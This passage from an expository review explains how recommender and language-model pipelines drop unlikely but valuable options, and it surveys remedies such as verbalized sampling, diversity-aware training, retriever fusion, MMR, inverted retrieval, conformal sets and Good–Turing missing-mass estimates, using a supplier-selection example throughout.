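Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes a searcher who must pay to learn each option's value and can keep only the best one.

In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Omega also costs more to develop and takes longer. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 after costs and interest, and omega only 19.7. Yet the company should develop omega first, because it won't have to pay for alpha if omega succeeds. Starting with omega gives an expected 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

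Weitzman gives each option a reservation price, z. Without delays or interest, it is the number that solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of inspection and X is the option's uncertain value. If the searcher already had something worth z, inspecting the option would be just barely worth the cost. The rule is to inspect the option with the highest reservation price first, and to stop when the best value found so far exceeds every remaining reservation price.

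For an option that is worth R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the reservation price is z = R − c/p, where c is the cost of inspecting it. If each inspection costs 1, the reservation price is 50 for C and 9 for A, so the manufacturer should inspect C first. That yields 13.1 on average after inspection costs, while starting with A yields 13 and inspecting only A yields 9. The order therefore changes the average by only 0.1, but leaving C out lowers it by about 4. Even with A already in hand, inspecting C is worthwhile at any cost up to 5.

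Only the upper end of an option's possible values affects its reservation price. If C saved 9 instead of nothing when it failed, its average would rise from 6 to 14.1, but its reservation price would still be 50.

Weitzman's rule assumes that the options' values are independent and that the searcher inspects an option before taking it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that both the order of inspection and the stopping point can change if the searcher may take an option without inspecting it. In the example, the manufacturer could inspect C and, if its value is low, take A uninspected, which yields 14. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) reports that simple rankings are then no longer optimal, but that the better of two simple policies always achieves at least half the best possible result. The two policies are following Weitzman's rule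 and taking the option with the highest average value without inspecting it.

### Choosing a team by test scores

An adviser usually presents a whole list at once instead of inspecting options one by one. In *Team Performance with Test Scores*, Kleinberg and Raghu (2015) analysed this version as a hiring problem. An employer tests candidates individually and picks k of them, and the team's result is the best result any member achieves.

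When a team is worth only as much as its best member, choosing the k candidates with the highest averages can produce a team worth about 1/k as much as the best one. Suppose ten safe candidates are each worth slightly more than 1, and ten long shots each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 1,000. Choosing by average selects the safe team, which is worth about 1. The team of long shots is worth almost 10 on average, because any one of them can succeed.

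The loss can't be greater than that. The expected best result of any team is at most the sum of its members' averages. That sum is at most k times the highest average in the pool, and the team chosen by averages includes the candidate with that average.

Kleinberg and Raghu propose scoring each candidate by its potential, meaning the expected value of the best of k independent tries. With two places on the list, k is 2, so C scores 60 × (1 − 0.9²) = 11.4, while A and B each score 10. C gets one place, and A or B gets the other.

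Teams chosen this way are provably within a factor of just under 30 of the best team, however large k is. For lists of two or ten, that worst-case guarantee is weaker than the one for ranking by average. Kleinberg and Raghu also proved that no individual score can guarantee a factor below 1.125. The results assume independent values, so they don't cover two suppliers that would fail together because they depend on the same foundry.

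Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, applied the same reasoning to types of product. Suppose a viewer wants a romance with 70% probability and an action film with 30%, and will watch only one film. Ranking films by their individual averages fills the list with romances. The best long list is mixed, in proportions that depend on how much the films vary in value:

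| Value of a film of the right type | Romances on the best list |
|---|---|
| Any value up to a maximum, all equally likely | 60% |
| Usually modest, with high values increasingly rare (exponential) | 70% |
| Occasionally enormous (Pareto, α = 2) | 84% |

When some options are worth far more than others, a more varied list isn't always better. If one romance in a hundred is a masterpiece, adding another romance to the list may benefit the viewer more than adding a first action film.

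### Most of the tail is wrong

The case for truncation is strong, most obviously because most unlikely options are bad. Holtzman and colleagues describe the tail as tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together receive too much probability. Finlayson and colleagues proved a guarantee for floors that depends on how far the model underestimates the tokens that belong. If the model never gives a token less than 95% of its true probability, the tokens that belong hold at least 95% of the model's total. Any token that doesn't belong then has at most 5%, so a floor of 5% removes them all.

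Checking the options afterwards may not solve the problem. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong as

(1 − α) × ε / ρ

where α is the share of all answers that are right, ε is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and ρ is the share of all answers that it accepts. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If 10% of answers are right, 31% of the accepted ones are wrong. If only 1% are right, 83% of the accepted ones are wrong. In the paper's tests on mathematics problems, false acceptances were more common on problems that needed more attempts before any answer passed.

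But an option can be worth listing even if it usually fails. C is worthless 90% of the time but still adds 5 when the judge is good. A low probability is also an unreliable sign that an option is bad. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found good continuations scattered among bad ones far down the list. In the sampling example, the 5% floor would remove three of the seven suppliers, including Gale. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that a rule can remove acceptable words even when the model's probabilities are accurate. If 60 words are acceptable and the rule keeps 50, it removes at least ten acceptable words.

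Moderate changes to the cutoff may matter little for problems with one right answer. In *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) ran pairs of sampling rules so that both produced the same text until their cutoffs made the text differ. In one comparison of min-p and top-p, about 94% of the pairs had diverged within 1,024 tokens. Yet in the eight comparisons that measured both divergence and accuracy, accuracy never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points. Most of those results came from single runs on mathematics and science questions. They suggest that keeping somewhat more of the tail neither hurts nor helps much on such questions.

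### Attention is scarce

Even good options take time to read. If checking C took the manufacturer more than 5 units of time, it would do better to leave C out and take A. *NOVA* (2026) models a similar constraint in software, where a checker makes fewer false acceptances as it uses more computation on each candidate. In the simplest case, doubling the computation per candidate halves the false acceptances, but the same total computation then covers only half as many candidates.

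This is a good reason to keep lists short, but not to fill them with the most probable options. A list of A and C is as short as a list of A and B. If the manufacturer has time to read only two profiles, reading about a second supplier with the same value as the first wastes half of that time.

### Long lists can worsen choices

Extra options can also put people off. In *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1.6 million shoppers on Alibaba's platforms who had asked a seller about a product without buying it. Each then received a message recommending one to four products. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, two products led to the most purchases, and the drop beyond two was larger for expensive items. Up to 64% of the drop came from people who didn't click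 on anything.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, combined 99 earlier results from 7,202 participants. Large selections did more harm when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they wanted to choose with little effort. A manufacturer looking for its first new supplier in years might meet all four conditions.

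A list also helps less if people simply follow its order. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models an algorithm that picks a few items and a person who chooses one of them. When the two are equally accurate and make independent errors, they pick the best item more often with a list of two than either would alone. When the person treats the algorithm's order as the truth but follows it imperfectly, the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone. When the order only partly influences the person's judgment, the best list may contain only one item.

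These findings support short lists more than they support cutting unlikely options. The Alibaba experiment measured purchases, not whether people bought the right thing. The added products were also similar to the one the shopper had asked about, so they were more like B than C. The anchoring result is partly an argument against showing a ranking, since the person adds something only by judging independently.

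### Wrong acceptances can be expensive

So far, the worst outcome of choosing C has been saving nothing. But if C might be an invented firm that takes a deposit and disappears, choosing it wrongly could lose 90. The yield from A and C then becomes 10 + 5h − 90f. The judge who is right 80% of the time now gets −4 instead of 12.2, and would need to reduce false acceptances from 20% to below 4.4% to justify including C.

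Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on programming problems. They drew up to 200 solutions to each problem, accepted the first that passed an ordinary set of tests, and used a larger set to check whether it worked. A working program earned 1 point, and the penalty for accepting a program with a bug ranged from 0 to 8 points. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For some weak models, it was zero when the penalty for a bug was more than 1 point.

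That is a strong argument against drawing more and more candidates when the checks are poor. But probability is a crude way to screen for harm, because a popular recommendation can be harmful too. Looking up suppliers in a company register would catch many invented ones while keeping real but obscure ones. In the formula, this lowers f without lowering h, which can make C worth listing again.

### When a cut is cheap and when it is costly

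Dropping an option does little harm if the list still contains an equally good one, as when the system drops B but keeps A. It also does little harm if the final judge is too weak to benefit from the missing option, and it may even help if that judge would otherwise gamble on C.

Mistakes usually matter less when the buyer can reverse the choice. A manufacturer that places small monthly orders can search again next month, so missing C costs one month's savings. But being able to switch also makes C cheaper to try, and a trial order may show more about C than any profile. If the system drops C every month, the buyer never runs that trial and can lose much more than one month's savings.

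Dropping an option matters more in a one-off decision. If the manufacturer is about to build its tooling around one supplier for ten years, it won't get another chance to consider a supplier that was left out. Dropping an option also loses more when its payoffs are more unequal, even if their average stays the same. Suppose the alternative is a sure 10, and the unlikely option is worth 6 on average. Keeping that option adds 1 if it is worth 12 half the time and nothing otherwise, 5 if it is worth 60 a tenth of the time, and 5.9 if it is worth 600 once in a hundred. A strong judge can capture nearly all of that gain.

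The loss is greatest when one system drops the same option for many people. Suppose C's process works either for every manufacturer or for none, and nobody can tell which without trying it. The first buyer to choose C over A gives up 4 on average. But if that buyer shares the result, 100 later buyers each have a 10% chance of gaining 50, for an expected total gain of 500. If every buyer's list leaves C out, nobody tries it and they all miss that chance.

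## Which methods keep unlikely options in the candidate set?

Nobody can try supplier C unless every stage of the pipeline keeps it. Probability floors, diverse beam search, ReSID's partial matching and Argus's expanded index each relax the filtering at one stage. Other methods change the prompt, the model's training, the search or how the system fills its list.

### Asking for several answers at once

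The cheapest repair is a different prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed asking a model for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. Their method works like this:

1. Ask for five answers to the request, each with a numerical probability.
2. Tell the model to sample from the full distribution or, for less obvious answers, to give only those with a probability below 0.10.
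3. Draw one answer using the stated probabilities, or pass all five to the next stage.
4. If five are too few, repeat the request or ask for five more in the same conversation.

Asking for a distribution helps the user because post-training pulls a model towards typical responses, and the typical response to that request is a range of suppliers. When the user asks for one supplier, the typical response is the favourite.

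In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly. Poems from Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 45.4% for diversity before post-training. After preference training, they scored 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling. A test with 40 factual questions, each with at least 20 right answers, is closer to advice. There, verbalized sampling found more of the right answers than the other prompts, and nearly all its answers were still correct.

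Some of the gain comes from asking for a list. On a four-point scale of variety, human raters gave pairs of jokes an average of 1.83 when the model wrote one joke at a time, 2.93 when it wrote five at once and 3.01 when it also stated probabilities. Stating probabilities mattered more for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 under the same three conditions.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit over a prompt that asks for every answer. The table shows the share of correct answers found after generating up to 100 answers to simple questions.

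| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Asks for all answers, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| System prompt without probabilities | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons, but the plain request for all answers beat the original verbalized sampling prompt on both models. So a buyer could start with "List every supplier here that could do this job" and add probabilities only if the list is still too narrow.

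Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality fell when they asked for too many answers in one call, so they usually asked for five. Quality fell more in small models than in large ones, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as their smaller versions.

### Are the stated probabilities right?

Drawing from the stated probabilities makes sense only if they are meaningful. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a distribution over US states, its average over ten trials was close to how often each state's name occurs in a large collection of web text, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12 (0 is a perfect match). But web frequency is a poor guide to choosing suppliers.

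Jang and colleagues compared drawing repeated answers from a model with asking it to describe the whole distribution in one response. When the prompt specified the correct probabilities, the repeated draws had an average total variation distance of 0.52 from them, compared with 0.03 for the descriptions. The researchers then asked GPT-4o how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. A single description was 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for the combined answers of 100 simulated people. Verbalized sampling did about as well as their own description prompt. However, both tasks gave the model the possible answers, so it never had to generate any options itself.

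Verbalized sampling failed with a much smaller model. When Arabi and colleagues tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the probabilities the model wrote were typically off by 0.71. Using them lowered the sampling error only from 0.59 to 0.52.

Stated probabilities can also change from one answer to the next. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, gave nine open models a list of 300 US airports and asked how likely a traveller was to choose each one. For departures from Indianapolis, they counted the airports that received any probability at all:

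| Llama model | One answer | 20 answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 29 | 100 |
| 70 billion parameters | 19 | 32 |
| 405 billion parameters | 30 | 54 |

The leading options settled quickly, and most of the remaining variation was among the unlikely ones. An option missing from one list may therefore appear in the next, even when the prompt named every option. The three Llama models differed from one another more than any one of them changed when the researchers altered the traveller or the context, so asking a second model may add more options than rewording the request. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show whether the added options were sensible.

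A stated probability of 5% for Gale gives the pump manufacturer a reason to read Gale's profile, but it is not an estimate of the chance that Gale is the right supplier.

### Different premises, roles and orders

A buyer can also change the assumptions. The manufacturer could ask for the best supplier if delivery time mattered most, then if cost over ten years mattered most, then if the three best-known firms were unavailable. Each assumption changes which names are likely, so a supplier that is unlikely under one can be the most likely under another. This works best when the assumptions reflect real uncertainty about what the buyer needs, because arbitrary ones can produce unsuitable suppliers.

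Giving the model different roles is less effective. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested prompts such as "You are role 3" and found that a model trained to use the roles produced answers 77% more varied in meaning than one given the same prompts without that training.

Changing the order of the options takes almost no extra effort. Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and varied the wording of the question from call to call, which brought simulated survey results 21% closer to the real ones. An adviser could likewise shuffle the 20 supplier profiles before each of several calls and combine the recommendations. Gale might be recommended when its profile comes first, but a poor supplier might be too.

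### Training a model to keep rare answers

Prompts leave the model's underlying probabilities alone, but training can change them. Ordinary preference training compares the best-scoring answer with the worst. Diverse preference optimisation, or DivPO, changes how developers choose the pair. As Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, it has five steps:

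1. Draw many answers to the same request.
2. Score each one with a reward model, which estimates quality.
3. Put the answers near the top of the score range in one group and those near the bottom in another.
4. Choose the rarest answer from the top group as the preferred one and the most common answer from the bottom group as the rejected one.
5. Train the model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

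Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100 and the cutoff for the top group is 75. The leading supplier scores 90 and has a probability of 50%, while Gale scores 80 and has a probability of 2%. Ordinary preference training would favour the leader, but DivPO would favour Gale. If the cutoff were 85, DivPO would no longer favour Gale, so the method depends heavily on the reward model and the cutoff.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on Llama 3.1 8B, which named more than 10% of its invented people Astrid. DivPO raised the variety of names, cities and jobs by up to 30% over the original model and 46% over ordinary preference training. On a task that asked for story keywords, variety rose by about 75% with similar quality. For the invented people, though, any correctly formatted answer counted as good during training. Suppliers are harder to judge, because there might be a good reason that a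 model rarely suggests one.

DivPO can't help an option that never appears in step 1. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) makes this point about alignment training generally, since such training acts only on sampled or collected answers. If earlier training has made Gale very improbable, Gale will almost never enter the pool.

*Forty Shades of Blue* describes a newer method, MoDA, which uses reinforcement learning to teach one model several modes. During training, six numbered roles answer the same request. Each answer earns a reward of the form

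reward = a × quality + b × gate × distance − penalties

The distance is from an answer to the most similar of the other five, so two roles gain little by giving the same answer. The gate is 1 if the answer passes a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. Developers set that threshold by scoring five answers from the original model and starting from the lowest score. The gate therefore blocks only very bad answers, and a separate quality reward encourages good ones. The penalties discourage tricks such as switching language to look different.

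Once the model is trained, a user can omit the role to get one ordinary answer, or run several roles to get a list. In 100 attempts to name a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 for the original Qwen3-8B.

Average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with the model's thinking switched off, but only from 75.8% to 76.8% with it switched on. With thinking on, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. The next table shows results for three open-ended tests with thinking on. Diversity is the average distance in meaning between answers, and each test has its own quality scale.

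| Test | Diversity before | Diversity after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (creative writing) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| HypoBench (scientific hypotheses) | 0.16 | 0.88 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| PreScience (research proposals) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

The training made hypotheses much more varied with little loss of quality, but the loss was substantial on creative writing. Some of the variety was shallow. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six trained roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "Night" or "Midnight". The training added no outside information, so the original model's knowledge still limited the range of answers.

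Reinforcement learning can also reward a whole set of answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) used this approach on medical and other questions. The model recovered correct alternatives that standard training missed, and it used fewer tokens overall, but training for a single answer still made the first choice more accurate. This trade-off matters in medicine because a model can keep finding one diagnosis while missing others recorded at the same visit, as *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) points out.

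If developers know how often each option should appear, they can train for those frequencies directly. Arabi and colleagues gave each draw the reward

2 × (target probability − share of the other draws with the same outcome)

Training rewards outcomes that appear too rarely and penalizes those that appear too often. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it lowered the model's probability of heads from 68% to 4%, which is still eight times the target. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, whereas supervised training on the same targets cut it from 58% to 48%. Advice rarely has a known target, since nobody can say how often a good adviser should name Gale.

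### More queries and more retrievers

None of this training helps if the supplier's profile never reaches the model. One fix is to search with several versions of the request, since each can return suppliers that the others miss. For example, a language model could reword "machined valve bodies" as "flow-control components" and "precision castings for pumps", and the retriever would search for all three.

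Rewordings can drift from the original request, and in Kim and colleagues' tests this drift made the search agent lose useful papers. It is therefore safer to keep all the results of the original request and add extra places for results from the rewordings than to fit both sets into the same 200 places.

Another method is to combine retrievers that make different mistakes, as keyword search and embedding models did on the LIMIT test. The union of their two lists keeps every supplier that either one found. If each list has 200 suppliers, the union has between 200 and 400, depending on the overlap.

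Many systems then shorten the union again, and the way they merge the lists can undo the repair. A common rule, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each document this score:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

The sum covers every list in which the document appears. A supplier ranked first by keyword search and missing from the other list scores 1/61, or 0.0164. A supplier ranked 60th in both lists scores 2/120, or 0.0167, so it ranks higher. Because the rule favors suppliers that appear in both lists, it can drop the ones that the second retriever was added to find. Reserving some places for each retriever's top results avoids this.

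Singh and a co-author's results suggest that a bigger pool doesn't guarantee a better answer. The extra suppliers have to be good, and the reranker has to rank them highly.

### Avoiding near-duplicates on the shortlist

A shortlist can waste places on options that are almost the same. Maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, fills the list one place at a time. At each step, it picks the candidate d with the highest value of

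λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

Here q is the request, s is any option already chosen, and sim is a similarity score. The first term raises an option's score for relevance to the request, and the second subtracts its similarity to the closest option already chosen. λ ranges from 0 to 1, and at 1 duplication has no effect on the score.

Take suppliers A, B and C from the earlier example, where A and B offered the same saving and C had an untested process. Suppose their relevance scores are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.70. A takes the first place. B's similarity to A is 0.95 and C's is 0.20, so with λ at 0.7 the scores for the second place are:

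- B: 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.33
- C: 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.43

C gets the place. If λ were above about 0.81, B would get it instead. A very low λ can favor suppliers that are barely relevant. At 0.3, a supplier with a relevance of 0.35 and no similarity to A would beat C by 0.105 to 0.07. MMR also depends on what the similarity score measures. Two profiles written in different styles can score as different even though both firms use the same foundry.

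Determinantal selection scores the list as a whole. It represents each option as an arrow whose length shows its quality and whose direction shows its kind. Two long arrows span a large area if they point in different directions, but very little if they point almost the same way. With three or more options, the area becomes a volume. The program either searches for a set with a large volume or draws sets at random, with probability proportional to the square of the volume.

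For two options with qualities a and b and similarity s, the squared area is a²b²(1 − s²). If we use relevance as the measure of quality, this is 0.06 for A and B and 0.38 for A and C, so a random draw would choose A and C about six times as often as A and B. Finding the best set exactly can take too long when there are many candidates, so programs often add one option at a time here too.

### When products look for people

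Recommenders can also reserve places for products that people rarely see. The simplest method is to fill those places at random. Suppose a marketplace with 10,000 suppliers gives one place on every list to a supplier drawn from the 9,980 that missed the top 20. Castell would have about a 0.01% chance of appearing for the pump manufacturer, so this hardly helps a single buyer. Over a million requests, though, each neglected supplier would appear about 100 times, which would give the system some evidence about all of them.

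Blahut and Koupil (2024), in *Bypassing the Popularity Bias*, tested a less wasteful version at Seznam.cz, a Czech online platform with millions of daily users. A normal retriever looks for the best items for each user. Their system, inverted retrieval, looks for the best users for each item:

1. Select publishers with high-quality specialist content but few readers.
2. Store a vector for each regular user.
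3. Use each neglected article's vector as the query and find the users closest to it.
4. Insert those articles into up to three of the 20 places on each user's list, after the normal ranking stage.
5. Stop supporting an article once enough people have seen it.

Reversing the search helps because an item no longer has to outrank every other item. Castell may rank 900th for the pump manufacturer, while the manufacturer ranks third among the buyers Castell might suit. Even a hidden document, which cannot rank first for any request, has a user who matches it best. Inserting the items after ranking also prevents one stage from rejecting everything that an earlier, exploratory stage proposes.

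Blahut and Koupil compared inverted retrieval with random placement in live tests. They measured changes in exposure relative to the normal system and the click rate for the inserted articles only.

| | Random users | Best users by score | Best users by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views going to the less popular half of all items | +9% | +10% | +33% |
| Supported articles reaching the minimum number of views | +181% | +41% | +45% |
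| Click rate compared with random | same | 3.6 times | 4 times |

The last two columns differ in how the system ordered articles competing for the same user. The better version put an article higher if that user ranked high among all the article's possible readers, regardless of the raw score. Random placement spread views across more of the supported articles but showed most of them to people who didn't want them.

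The better version lowered the platform's overall clicks per user by 1.7% and its click rate by 1.0%. It also led the main recommender, which trained partly on the new clicks, to recommend 18% more distinct items. After the company adopted the method permanently, the reserved places supplied only about 40% of an article's minimum views, and the normal recommender supplied the rest.

This is strong evidence that reserved places can break the loop that keeps unseen items unseen, but weaker evidence that they improve advice, since clicks don't measure whether people were glad they had read an article. New articles still needed random placement because the system had no clicks to learn their vectors from.

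### A list with a guarantee

All these methods make a good option more likely to appear, but none says how often it will. Conformal prediction chooses the length of the list so that it contains the right answer at a stated rate, such as 90%. It needs past requests with known answers, which it uses for calibration:

1. Take 99 past requests that resemble future ones.
2. For each, find the probability p that the model gave the right answer, and record 1 − p as the score.
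3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new request, list every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The new request's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the old ones, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although the lists may then be very long. If the threshold were 0.97, the list would include every supplier with a probability of at least 0.03, which would keep six of the seven suppliers in the earlier example and exclude Gale. A conformal set of this kind applies a probability floor to whole answers and sets that floor from past results.

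The guarantee also holds only on average. If 85% of requests are routine and the list contains the right supplier for 99% of them, overall coverage is still 90% when the list contains the right supplier for only 40% of the specialist requests. A buyer with an unusual need could get a much worse list than they would expect from the overall figure. The guarantee no longer applies if the mix of requests changes after calibration.

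Language models add another difficulty, because nobody can list and score every possible answer. Instead, the system samples a limited number of answers and builds the candidate set from those. If the sample contains the right answer for only 70% of requests, no method of choosing from the sample can include it for 90%.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, solved this by adding an entry called "Everything Else", which stands for every answer the model hasn't produced. A list with that entry always counts as containing the right answer. Adding it to every list would meet any target but give the user no information, so the method aims to use it as rarely as possible. In the example, at least 20% of the lists would need it.

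The system decides when to include "Everything Else" by estimating the missing mass, the probability that the next draw is something not yet seen. "Everything Else" gets a score of 2 minus that estimate, while an answer already drawn gets 1 minus its estimated probability. If the threshold is 1.4, "Everything Else" is included whenever the estimated missing mass is at least 0.6. The system also makes more draws for requests where another draw is likely to reveal something new.

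Noorani and colleagues compared this with two earlier methods, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, after adding the same place to both. The table shows how often each method needed that place when all three averaged the same number of draws.

| Task | Target coverage | New method | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes from code | 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
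| Working out dates | 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

The new method met all three targets, but the questions each had one right answer and the models were small by current standards. A request for a supplier may have several good answers, and the guarantee would cover only the one recorded in the calibration data. "Everything Else" also doesn't name Gale, though the manufacturer can see from it that the search may be incomplete, which an ordinary list of three wouldn't show.

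### Matching the repair to the cut

A repair that works only with the options left after a cut can't restore the ones the cut removed. If the retriever drops Castell, MMR can't put it on the shortlist, and shuffling the 20 surviving profiles won't help either. Verbalized sampling could name Castell only if the model remembered the firm from training. Inverted retrieval avoids the earlier cuts by running its own search and adding the results after ranking. A developer who doesn't know which step removes an option could easily add a repair in the wrong place.

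| Method | Stage repaired | Extra cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | Writing the answer | Longer answers, sometimes of lower quality | Good for variety, mixed for the accuracy of the probabilities |
| Premises, roles and shuffling | Writing the answer | One call for each version | Modest: shuffling helped in surveys, and roles alone did less than training |
| Diversity-aware training | The model's own probabilities | A training run and sometimes lower quality | Good on small models, mostly for creative tasks |
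| Reworded queries | Retrieval | One search for each wording | Mixed, because rewordings can drift |
| Union of retrievers | Retrieval | A second index and a longer list | Good that errors differ, mixed that answers improve |
| MMR and determinantal selection | Shortlisting | Comparisons between candidates | The arithmetic is sound, but the benefit depends on the similarity score |
| Inverted retrieval | The final list, bypassing earlier cuts | 1.7% fewer clicks per user in the live test | Strong for exposure, from one company |
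| Conformal sets with a place for unseen answers | None, but warns that an answer may be missing | Past requests with known answers, and repeated draws | Proven on average, tested on questions with one right answer |

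## How can one estimate how much is missing?

People are poor judges of what a search has missed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Across 51 topics, they had found 20% on average. About 79% of what they retrieved was relevant, and Grossman and Cormack warn that people often mistake such accuracy for completeness.

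The pump manufacturer could make the same mistake with a list of good suppliers. Instead of guessing, developers can estimate how much is missing by drawing many answers from the same system, sampling what a filter discarded, or comparing two sources.

### Counting what turned up once

Suppose a developer runs the adviser 200 times and it names one supplier each time. The runs produce 12 distinct suppliers, of which four appear once and two appear twice. The missing mass, or the chance that the next draw is new, is then about

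f₁ / n = 4 / 200 = 2%

where f₁ is the number of options seen once and n is the number of draws. This is the Good–Turing estimate. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to a 1953 paper in which I. J. Good reported on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

The estimate works because four of the 200 draws each named a supplier that appeared in none of the other 199, so the next draw should name a new supplier about 4 times in 200. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact identity. An option with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that n − 1 draws miss the option and the next one finds it. Adding this up over all options gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws.

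The Chao estimate gives a total number of options instead of a probability:

S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 12 + 16 / 4 = 16

S is the number of distinct options seen, and f₂ is the number seen twice. About four suppliers therefore remain unseen. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* that this estimate is a lower bound, because the formula gives the smallest total that fits the counts. The missing 2% could belong to four suppliers at 0.5% each or to 400 at 0.005% each. Spangher and colleagues use a slightly different version of the formula, S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), which gives a total of 14 suppliers here.

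### How fragile are these numbers?

The Chao estimate can change a lot with a single draw. If one of the suppliers seen once had turned up again, f₁ and f₂ would both be 3, and the total would be 13.5. If one of the suppliers seen twice had turned up only once, f₁ would be 5, f₂ would be 1, and the total would be 24.5. The estimated missing mass would range only from 1.5% to 2.5%.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) studies this problem in small samples. In its example, a language model gave 15 answers when asked which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It named Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. The Good–Turing estimate is 3/15, or 20%, and the Chao formula gives an estimate of 2.25 unseen answers.

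The researchers did not know the true figures, so they assumed 21 unseen answers with a probability of 1% each. Under that assumption, the Good–Turing estimate is almost exactly right, while Chao's estimate falls short by nearly 19 of the 21. The researchers' own method pulls unstable estimates towards 50%, but here it moves the missing mass only from 20% to 20.4%. On artificial data, their method estimated missing mass about as well as Good–Turing. Taking more draws helps more than improving the formula. According to *NOVA*, general guarantees for Good–Turing allow an error of roughly 1/√n, or 7 percentage points for 200 draws and 1 point for 10,000.

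Wrong answers also distort the counts. Iran and Russia are counted as answers even though they are not close allies of the United States. Invented answers distort the counts more because they tend to differ each time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for one person's birthday, gave three different wrong dates. Each would count as an option seen once. If two of the four suppliers seen once do not exist, the estimated total falls from 16 to 11. The developer should therefore check the names before counting them.

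Kalai and colleagues also apply the once-seen count to training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that names obscure suppliers from memory may make the same kind of error.

### When the estimate falls to zero

These formulas can give an estimate of zero missing options even when a cutoff has removed several good ones. In the earlier example with seven suppliers, top-p at 0.9 kept four names, the least likely of which had a probability of about 8% after the cut. In 200 draws, all four will almost certainly appear several times. With no supplier appearing just once, the estimated missing mass is zero and the estimated total is four. Gale and two others, which held 9% of the model's probability, are still excluded, and more draws make the wrong estimate look more certain.

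The estimates describe what this sampler has not yet produced with this prompt and these settings. *NOVA* proves a related limit for systems that retrain on their own accepted answers. If retraining never widens the range of answers a system can generate, the system never discovers anything outside its original range.

Switching off the cutoff avoids this problem, because Gale would then appear at least once in 200 draws about 98% of the time. But the estimate still depends on the model and the prompt. Spangher and colleagues estimated that 337 useful prompt fragments existed for one task when they used suggestions from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and 1,061 when they used suggestions from a frontier model.

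### How many theorems does a model know?

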